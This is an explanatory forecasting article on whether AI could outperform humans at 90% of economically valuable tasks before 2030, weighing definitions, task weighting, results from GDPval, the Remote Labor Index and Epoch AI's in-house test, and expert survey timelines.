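# Could artificial superintelligence, defined as superiority at 90% of economically valuable tasks, appear before 2030?

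## What superiority at 90% of economically valuable tasks means

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that exceeds humans across nearly all domains. Writers usually distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is at about human level across most mental tasks, though they disagree about where either begins. In this forecast, an AI system counts as superintelligent once it outperforms humans at 90% of economically valuable tasks, a definition that one could in principle check against labour statistics. The deadline is 31 December 2029. Many published forecasts are for AGI "by 2030", which can mean the end of that year, so they may allow twelve more months.

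The 90% threshold is a working definition, much weaker than what most authors mean by superintelligence. How much weaker depends on choices the definition leaves open.

### How the systems work

The systems most likely to meet the threshold before 2030 descend from large language models, programs that learn to produce text, code and computer commands from very large amounts of data. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, describes how companies make them. In the first stage, pretraining, engineers give internet text with gaps in it to a neural network, which contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network predicts the missing text, and a program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the prediction more accurate. The engineers repeat this over trillions of pieces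 of data.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. In the older version, human raters pick the answer they find most useful. Since 2024, companies have relied heavily on problems with checkable answers, such as maths puzzles. The model writes out its reasoning, and if the final answer is right, training reinforces that way of reasoning. OpenAI's o1, an early product of this method, scored 70% in 2024 on a set of hard science questions, about the same as people with PhDs in the relevant field. It is still disputed how well the method works for tasks without quickly checkable answers, such as business strategy. The dispute matters here because much paid work consists of such tasks.

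A trained model can also use more or less computation on each answer. If it reasons for longer, or tries a problem a hundred times and takes the most common result, accuracy tends to rise, but so does the cost of running it.

An AI agent is a reasoning model with a memory and access to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment. Once someone gives it a goal, it makes a plan. It then uses a tool to take a step, stores the result and revises the plan, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or gives up. Claims about AI doing whole jobs, rather than answering questions about them, are mostly about agents.

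### AGI, superintelligence and the 90% threshold

The best-known economic definition of AGI is in the charter that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in 2018. OpenAI describes AGI there as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 90% threshold is plainly a relative of this. It makes the same comparison over the same kind of work, and it raises "most", which begins just above half, to nine tenths. (OpenAI itself now puts less weight on the term: Sam Altman, its chief executive, issued new principles in 2026 that, on the account in heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), are less about AGI and more about the present.)

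*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) uses an even closer definition. It surveyed machine-learning researchers on when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. This is almost the same 90% threshold, but it also specifies which humans the machines are compared with. The survey called this "human-level machine intelligence".

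Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to popularize the term "superintelligence", used it to mean something much more demanding, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with people. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used this wording when he polled senior AI researchers. A system could outperform the typical accountant, the typical programmer and other typical workers at 90% of economically valuable tasks without being *much* smarter than the *best* people at any of them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses a similarly demanding definition, systems "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks".

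*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a still stricter definition. It uses AGI for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI for one that beats large groups of human experts at virtually everything. For example, an ASI would reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. The 90% threshold is far lower. However, the paper also says that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks, and no higher, would "arguably" count as a form of superintelligence, somewhere between the two definitions. Calling the 90% threshold superintelligence is therefore defensible if the comparison is with a human expert, but a stretch if it is with the median worker.

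Another DeepMind paper helps explain why one phrase can have such different meanings. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems by depth (how good the system is at a task) and breadth (how many tasks it is good at). It measures depth in percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th, an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and the paper calls a general system at the top level ASI.

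The levels define exactly how well a system must perform, but only loosely how many tasks it must cover. The 90% threshold sets the share of tasks but leaves the standard of performance open, since "outperform humans" could mean any row of the table. If the comparison is with the median worker, the threshold is near Competent AGI. If it is with the best human alive, the threshold is near ASI in this scheme, though still short of Bostrom's definition. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's charter definition at Exceptional, one step below the top, even though the charter mentions no percentile.

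An economic threshold most naturally compares the AI with the people now paid to do the work. On that reading, it belongs with the definitions of AGI and would fall short of some of them. For example, Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "full" AGI for systems at or above top expert level on essentially all human cognitive tasks, and puts superintelligence beyond that.

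### What the phrase leaves open

Applying this definition requires a list of tasks, a weight for each task, and a test of whether the AI is better at it. The AI meets the threshold if the tasks it is better at carry at least 90% of the total weight.

Economists already have a list of the tasks that make up paid work. The standard source is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of nearly a thousand occupations. *Working with AI* (2025) describes the usual method, which goes back to work by Autor, Levy and Murnane. Researchers split each occupation into its common tasks, measure something about each task, and add up the results by occupation. O*NET covers only what Americans now do for pay, so it leaves out housework, unpaid care, and any new work that appears once AI has taken over some of the old.

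Whether AI reaches the 90% threshold depends partly on how tasks are weighted. If every task counts equally, the result depends on how finely the list divides them. Splitting "prepares reports" into two entries, for example, doubles the weight of report-writing. Weighting tasks by hours worked avoids this problem. Weighting by wages does too, but it counts an hour of a surgeon's time for much more than an hour of a cleaner's. It also favours AI, because the computer-based jobs that AI does best tend to pay better.

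Superiority at 90% of tasks does not imply that AI could do 90% of jobs, because the effect depends on how those tasks are spread across occupations. An AI that is better at nine tasks out of ten in every occupation meets the threshold but cannot take over any job from end to end. An AI that is better at every task in nine out of ten equally large occupations, and useless in the last, also meets it and could replace 90% of workers. The Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* discusses the first case. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that the remaining tenth of a job could expand to fill the day while the worker becomes far more productive. The think tank replies that lawyers with 90% of their work automated might instead have less work, and there would be fewer lawyers. It accepts task-level analysis as a starting point but objects to treating a job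 as a checklist of tasks to cross off.

Whether physical work counts makes the largest difference. Morris and colleagues exclude it because they think physical ability makes a system more general but isn't a precondition for AGI. METR's *AGI*, an overview from a research organisation that tests AI systems, also excludes it, using the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including months-long projects. The question that Zhang and colleagues put to researchers did not exclude physical work. OpenAI's charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts, but Morris and colleagues cite the closure of OpenAI's robotics team in 2021 as a sign that the company did not have it in mind. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives this ambiguity as a reason to drop the term AGI, since systems could threaten national security and still fail to qualify "because they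 cannot fold clothes or drive cars".

Superiority depends on which human the AI is compared with. People differ enormously at any given kind of work, and Keep the Future Human concludes that there is no single "human level" to reach. The median paid worker, the seasoned professional and the world's best practitioner are all reasonable choices, and AI could easily surpass them years apart. It is less obvious which tools the human may use. Genewein and colleagues fix the technology at 2010 because better tools keep raising human performance. A radiologist in 2029 will presumably have AI software. An AI that beats the unaided radiologist might lose to a radiologist who uses that same AI, and it is not clear which comparison the 90% threshold refers to.

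The definition also doesn't specify how much better the AI must be. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a formal test. It groups tasks into families and, for each family, divides the AI's average lead in quality over a group of human experts by the standard error of that lead. If the result is at least 2, the AI counts as superhuman in that family. "Coverage" is the share of families in which it passes. The 90% threshold in effect requires coverage of 0.9, with families weighted by economic value and perhaps with ordinary workers in place of experts. Applying the test this way would keep one of its weaknesses, which is that dividing by the standard error tests whether an advantage is real, not whether it is large. Suppose the AI is ahead by 1 point on average and the gap varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10. Over 100 tasks, the standard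 error is 1 and the ratio is 1, so the AI fails. Over 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.5 and the ratio is 2, so the same AI passes.

Average quality can also hide unreliability. 80,000 Hours gives the example of booking a hotel, which takes tens of small steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a chain of 20 steps about 12% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 82% of the time. The required success rate can therefore greatly change the date when AI meets the definition. On METR's tests, as of September 2026, the best models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person more than 16 hours, but an 80% chance only on tasks that take about three hours. The sensible standard is probably the human error rate for each task, which is low for an air traffic controller and fairly high for someone who drafts marketing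 copy.

Cost matters because a model can become more accurate by using more computation. Some definitions include it. The one in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, requires machines to do tasks better "and more cheaply" than people. Including cost could delay the date at which AI meets the 90% threshold by a few years. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively in their view, that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, an AI that could do a job for sixteen times the human wage in December 2029 would match the wage at the end of 2031, so it would meet the deadline only if the definition ignored cost.

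The last question is whether the AI must do the work or only be able to do it. Morris and colleagues argue for ability, because if a definition requires AI to have replaced workers, then licensing law, liability and public distaste can postpone AGI for reasons unrelated to what the technology can do. AI Impacts likewise told its respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". METR lists two definitions that a system could meet only after deployment, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP. The word "outperforms" fits ability better. On that reading, a model still unreleased on 31 December 2029 would count, provided that somebody had tested it on enough kinds of work to establish its superiority.

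### A worked example with remote work

Research from the pandemic allows a rough estimate of how much physical work matters to the 90% threshold. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) used O*NET surveys of working conditions to rule out every occupation with a feature that makes home working impossible, such as daily work outdoors or a heavy reliance on operating vehicles. The remaining occupations made up 37% of US jobs. These jobs pay better than average, so they account for 46% of wages, assuming that all occupations work the same hours.

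An AI that is superior to humans at all of this remote work and nothing else would pass the 90% threshold if only remote work counts. If all paid work counts, it would reach 46% by wages, about half the threshold. To reach 90%, it would need another 44 of the remaining 54 percentage points, or about 81% of non-remote work by wages. In general, if r percent of all work is remote, such an AI would also need to be superior at a share (90 − r) / (100 − r) of the rest.

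The estimate of r is debatable. Dingel and Neiman call theirs an upper bound because they excluded only jobs with clear obstacles to remote work. They also rated occupations by their own judgement, which gave lower figures. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published a newer estimate in *Consequences of automating remote work*. It had the language model GPT-4o label every task in O*NET as remote or not, and a small sample was checked manually. About 34% of tasks were labelled remote, but only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled that way.

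| Estimate | Remote share (r) | Share of the rest needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman, by wages | 46% | 81% |
| Same, by jobs | 37% | 84% |
| Same, own judgement, by wages | 42% | 83% |
| Same, own judgement, by jobs | 32% | 85% |
| Epoch AI, by tasks | 34% | 85% |
| Same, occupations with all top five tasks remote | 13% | 89% |

The last column varies little between rows because the AI can fall short on at most 10 percentage points of all work, and non-remote work is far more than that in every row. Any shortfall in remote work counts toward the same 10 points. If the AI were superior at 95% of remote work by wages, the shortfall would use up 2.3 points, and the AI would need to be superior at about 86% of non-remote work. If the definition covers only remote work, the AI needs to be superior at 90% of that work, which accounts for only about 41% of all wages.

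The remainder in the second column is mostly work that people have to do in person. Dingel and Neiman classify all computer and mathematical jobs and 97% of legal jobs as doable from home, compared with 5% of healthcare practitioners' jobs and none in construction or food preparation. To outperform people at 81% of this remainder, an AI would need capable robots by the end of 2029.

Shares of jobs only approximate shares of tasks. A nurse also writes notes and a builder also prepares estimates, and an AI could be superior at those tasks without having hands. Epoch AI classes 34% of tasks but only 13% of occupations as remote, perhaps because much remote work is part of jobs that are not remote. Shares of jobs can also overstate how much work is remote. Dingel and Neiman counted 98% of America's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which was reasonable in April 2020, when schools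 were teaching online. Excluding teachers lowers the share of remote jobs by about six percentage points. Epoch AI suggests that the pandemic had temporarily changed people's standards for adequate remote service, and that a study of what AI agents can automate needs a different standard from a study of who can stay at home.

These figures all describe the United States, but the definition does not specify a country. Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other countries and found that fewer jobs can be done remotely in poorer economies. In Mexico and Turkey, the share was under 25%. An AI superior at all remote work there would still have to be superior at 87% or more of the remaining work to reach the 90% threshold.

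## How AI now performs on paid professional work

No one has yet tested AI on all the tasks that the 90% threshold covers. The two tests that come closest, both released in autumn 2025, cover only work done on a computer, and their results seem to conflict. On GDPval, which OpenAI built, the best model at launch matched or beat professionals in nearly half of all comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI, the best AI agent completed one project in forty to a client's standard. Scores on both have since risen a lot but remain far apart.

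### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from 44 digital occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and in each they picked the roughly five digital occupations with the highest total pay. They counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks in O*NET were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. They used GPT-4o to label the tasks.

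Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must quote a customer a price. The model gets a price list, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and returns an Excel file. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

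The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. The grader is another professional from the same occupation, who reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. One comparison takes more than an hour on average. Each model attempts each task three times, and three graders compare each attempt with the human's work, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The headline score adds the model's wins, where the grader prefers its work, and its ties, where the grader finds the two equally good.

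The grading is not perfectly blind, because some responses contain clues to which model wrote them. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders agreed only 71% of the time, so the verdict on any single task is uncertain.

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the top score, 47.6%. GPT-5 scored 38.8%, according to CoinGeek. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released about 15 months earlier, scored 13.7%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties.

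Some of the early losses had little to do with professional skill. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, which disappeared when Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to convert its files to images and check the layout. This instruction and other fixes to the prompt together raised its win rate by five points. Tidier documents may also explain part of the later rise.

It is hard to tell how the newest models compare with professionals. OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, but gives no win rate against professionals. The testing firm Artificial Analysis independently runs the 220 public tasks from the original GDPval, but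 it has a model compare the AI outputs only with each other, so the resulting rankings don't show how the models compare with people. The best current models would presumably score above 74% on the original test, which Brand and Burnham already considered the closest to saturation of the three they reviewed.

### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, bought samples of their past work, and added some projects from elsewhere. Filtering left 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the deliverable the professional produced.

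The projects are much longer than GDPval's tasks. On average, they took the professionals 28.9 hours and cost $633. The medians are far lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. One public example, a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, took the freelancer 60 hours. Another is an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments.

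For each project, three evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's. The AI's version passes if a majority judge that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work and that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's version. Agreement among the evaluators is above 94%. The share of projects that pass is called the "automation rate". Unlike GDPval's graders, these evaluators know which deliverable is the human's.

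The best agent at launch, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects, or 6 out of 240. According to Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, about 46% of the failures involved amateurish quality, such as child-like drawings, and 36% involved incomplete work, such as truncated videos. Others involved corrupt files, or a house whose design changed between views. The few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

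By mid-2026 the top score had risen to 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 earned that score, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5 because evaluators could at first score only 218 of the projects.) Anthropic and OpenAI have each released stronger models since, so 15.8% probably understates what the best AI could do in late 2026.

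Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the first round had one hour per project and little relevant software. Now they have up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip if they need one, and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent reviews the work as a demanding client would, and the first revises it until the reviewer is satisfied or the money runs out. The spending limit has risen from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. A fair test of ability should give the AI proper tools, so these changes don't count against the new score, but they make the trend look steeper than the models' progress alone would.

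Cost could also matter to the 90% threshold. If every attempt used the full $150 spending limit and 15.8% succeeded, each accepted project would cost about $950, roughly 50% more than the average project cost with a human. Most attempts stay under the limit, so the true cost is lower, but neither figure includes the time someone would spend finding the good deliverables among the bad ones.

### Why the scores differ so widely

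The gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appears even when the same model is tested on both. GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of comparisons on GDPval and completed 1.7% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% and completed 2.5%, although the two tests used different reasoning settings.

The main reason is probably that the two benchmarks require different kinds of output. GDPval tasks mostly call for research and writing, delivered as text or Office files. Remote Labor Index projects mostly call for visual or audio work, partly because evaluators had to be able to judge every deliverable in a web viewer. Language models are much better with text than with 3D geometry or video. The first successes on the Remote Labor Index fit this explanation, since they included report writing and data retrieval, which resemble GDPval tasks. The agents' tools make the weakness worse,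 because Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux computers that the agents use, so they have to use free alternatives.

A whole project also offers more ways to fail than a single document, because errors compound over many steps, as they do when booking a hotel. But this can't be the whole explanation, because we would then expect longer projects to go worse, and the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index stay flat or rise slightly as human completion time increases. Models still fail at some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, yet finish some long coding jobs in minutes.

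Scores also depend on how carefully the work is checked. One project required a floor plan and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and malformed. An evaluator who looked only at the picture might have passed it. When the Center for AI Safety replaced human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, nearly three times the human figure of 6.3%. GDPval's official scores come from human experts, but people can also be fooled by work that looks good, and Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how either test gets its graders to think like a paying customer.

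Both tests give the AI everything it needs at the start, so differences in context explain less of the gap between their scores than one might expect. This setup is fairly realistic for freelancers, who often know nothing about a client beyond the brief, but less so for employees, who have to work out which of many files are relevant and what their boss wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when they received less context. Both scores are therefore probably higher than they would be for ordinary office work, and GDPval's is probably inflated more.

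### A test on one organisation's own work

Epoch AI tested models more realistically by giving them tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools themselves. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) scored the results against the standards they apply to human employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

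That result means something quite different from GDPval's similar-sounding 74%, because Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task. The models did well on clearly defined parts, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on parts that needed judgement. For instance, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

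*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models after the November releases, and again none met the employee standard. The result slightly understates what AI can do, because Epoch AI removes tasks that AI has mastered. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that work. The test therefore can't measure what share of tasks AI can do. It also covers only the work of one small research organisation, which hardly represents the economy.

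Other recent scores should be read with the same care. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher on a measure that gives partial credit. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, but a partly completed invoice is of little use to an employer. On AutomationBench, which tests multi-step business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 53.9%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

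### A win rate is not a share of tasks

GDPval's 74% is a share of comparisons, while the 90% threshold is a share of tasks. The score therefore doesn't mean that AI is better at 74% of tasks, or that it is 16 points from the threshold. To see the difference, suppose that all types of task carry equal weight and that AI is superior at a type if it wins more than half of the comparisons for that type.

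| Win rate by type of task | Overall win rate | Share of types at which AI is superior |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every type | 60% | 100% |
| 95% on 80% of types, 30% on the rest | 82% | 80% |
| 51% on 90% of types, 0% on the rest | 46% | 90% |
| 100% on 89% of types, 50% on the rest | 94.5% | 89% |

The AI in the first row passes the 90% threshold easily, and the AI in the second fails it despite an overall win rate 22 points higher. The last two rows are close to the extremes. If the AI is superior at a share s of types, its overall win rate W is highest when it wins every comparison on those types and exactly half on the others. W is therefore at most s + (1 − s)/2, so s is at least 2W − 1. A win rate of 90% guarantees superiority at only 80% of types, and guaranteeing 90% of types requires a win rate of 95%. But an AI could be superior at 90% of types with a win rate barely above 45%. Between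 45% and 95%, the overall win rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the AI has reached the threshold.

GDPval's headline measure also counts ties as wins, so an AI that tied every comparison would score 100% without being superior at anything. Counting a tie as half a win is fairer, and lowers GPT-5.2 Pro's score from 74% to 67%. By the formula, a score of 67% means it was superior at between 34% and 100% of GDPval's task types, ignoring sampling error.

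Separate win rates for each type of task would solve the problem, but GDPval's public subset is too small to estimate them reliably. With five tasks per occupation, the standard error of an occupation's win rate can be as large as 22 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a true rate of 60% from one of 50%. Grading all 30 tasks per occupation would reduce the error to about 9 points, but it would be expensive.

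The Remote Labor Index has the same problem of averaging over different kinds of work, and it also sets a high bar. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes produce worse work than the first, so a typical professional would score below 100%. Two equally good freelancers should each match or beat the other at least half the time. An AI could therefore equal the typical freelancer with a score well below 90%, though not with 15.8%.

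### What both tests leave out

Both tests exclude physical work, such as building, cooking, cleaning, driving and hands-on care. They also exclude much desk work. GDPval has no tasks that depend on proprietary software, personal data, extensive unwritten know-how or talking to other people. The Remote Labor Index has no tasks that require dealing with a client, such as tutoring and customer service, and none whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excludes back-end programming, at which AI is strong, because the evaluators could not easily judge it in a web viewer.

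Even within digital work, the benchmarks' coverage is thin. Patwardhan and colleagues chose GDPval's 44 occupations from wage data on 831. Their method excludes sectors that contribute less than 5% of GDP and favours occupations with the largest total pay. Mazeika and colleagues left out 41 of Upwork's 64 categories, and freelance work is only a small part of remote work.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose test domains by their share of GDP or from O*NET. Their test, GDPx, covers eleven fields in which they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection makes sense for tracking the most advanced models but is unsuitable for judging the 90% threshold, which also counts routine work, including work for which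 nobody would pay the price of Fable 5.2.

### What a 90% score would show

A score of 90% on GDPval would mean that AI matched or beat an experienced professional's document in nine out of ten comparisons, once someone had worked out what was needed and gathered the files. This would be strong evidence that AI was superior at most well-specified desk tasks, but not that it could do the jobs those tasks come from, or that its failures in the remaining tenth were harmless. Brand and Burnham expect that people working with AI that scores this highly would spend more time planning, delegating and checking, but they do not expect high scores to mean that AI could do digital jobs from end to end.

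A score of 90% on the Remote Labor Index would be more impressive, because it would mean that clients could give AI whole projects and accept most of the results. It would probably also require AI to overcome its weakness in visual and spatial work, which would help in many other occupations. Such a score still wouldn't show that AI could manage a client, work in a team for months, or do anything outside a computer. If physical work counts, AI could score 100% on both tests and still be well short of superiority at 90% of economically valuable tasks.

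The Remote Labor Index allows only a crude estimate of when AI might score 90%. Its top score rose by 13.3 points in about eight months, between October 2025 and the middle of 2026. If it kept gaining points at that pace, it would reach 90% in early 2030, just after the deadline. However, test scores often follow an S-curve, in which progress is slow near zero and much faster in the middle. If this one does, it makes more sense to extrapolate the odds of success, which grew about sevenfold over the same period. At that growth rate, the score would reach 90% in autumn 2027. Both dates are probably too early, because some of the rise came from longer time limits, better software and bigger budgets, and the testers can't repeat most of those gains.

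## What surveys of researchers and forecasters say

In the largest surveys, AI researchers and people with good forecasting records typically estimate that the chance of human-level AI won't reach 50% until the 2040s or later. These estimates are weaker evidence than they seem, because small changes to the question shift the answers by decades, and because researchers and forecasters have recently underestimated AI on most questions where their predictions can be checked.

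### AI Impacts' survey of researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It sent out its fourth survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. It emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences or in one journal, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

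The response rate was 10%, so self-selection could have considerably biased the results. AI Impacts also says the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues surveyed. Those researchers would presumably have given earlier dates.

The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and assume that science continues without major disruption. Their combined answers give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, compared with 2061 in the first survey.

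To calculate the equivalent date in 2023, AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times) to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%. This average can hide a lot of disagreement. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2035 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50% in 2035, even though neither researcher's own 50% date is 2035.

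The 2023 results also allow a rough estimate of what the newer survey implies for 2030. The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors* reports a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. These figures roughly fit a model in which HLMI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has the same chance of arriving each year. The probability after t years is then 1 − 2^(−t/h), where h is the number of years until the probability reaches 50%. For 2023, h is 24, and the formula gives 11% after four years, close to the reported 10%. If the 2024 answers follow the same pattern, with h at 18, the chance of HLMI by the end of 2029 is about 18%.

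### Why two similar questions give dates decades apart

AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents give far later dates for this milestone.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task (HLMI) | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
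| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

These dates are hard to reconcile because an occupation is a set of tasks. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, but think differences in the definitions and in how they asked the questions may contribute.

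Some respondents may be answering a question about adoption, although AI Impacts asks only what machines could do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, and busy researchers probably can read the question the same way. Respondents may also find it easier to imagine a machine passing a test on an unspecified task than replacing a surgeon.

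The same formula gives full automation about a 5% chance by the end of 2029. Either event would put AI past the 90% threshold, so a consistent respondent should give the threshold at least as high a probability as HLMI. But the respondents as a group aren't consistent, and nobody knows whether their answers about tasks or occupations are closer to what they believe. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, recommends combining the two questions and showing the spread of individual answers. Combining them gives a later date than the usual headline figure.

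Estimates also depend on who is surveyed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll whose median respondent gave a 50% chance of a similar milestone around 2040–2050. A short version of those results was published in 2014, two years before AI Impacts' first survey produced an estimate of 2061. The most recent estimate in that series, 2042, is much earlier than 2061 but close to what another group of experts expected more than a decade ago.

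### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events. Its forecasts on AGI come from a survey round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

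LEAP's definition of AGI resembles the 90% threshold but applies to each occupation separately. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that beat top professionals at everything except, say, negotiating contracts could easily pass the 90% threshold for remote work and still fail LEAP's definition because of a single occupation that consists mostly of negotiation. LEAP's definition also requires no physical skills, so a system that met it wouldn't necessarily meet the 90% threshold if physical work counts.

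The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier median date, 2047. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives this century, they overstate the experts' confidence. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050, though only approximately, since the figures are medians of different answers. The chance by the end of 2029 would be lower still.

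The question may push the dates back because AGI counts as having arrived only when more than half of the panel agrees that it has, and agreement could take years. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22% said that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews used a definition that was much easier to meet, requiring at least the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

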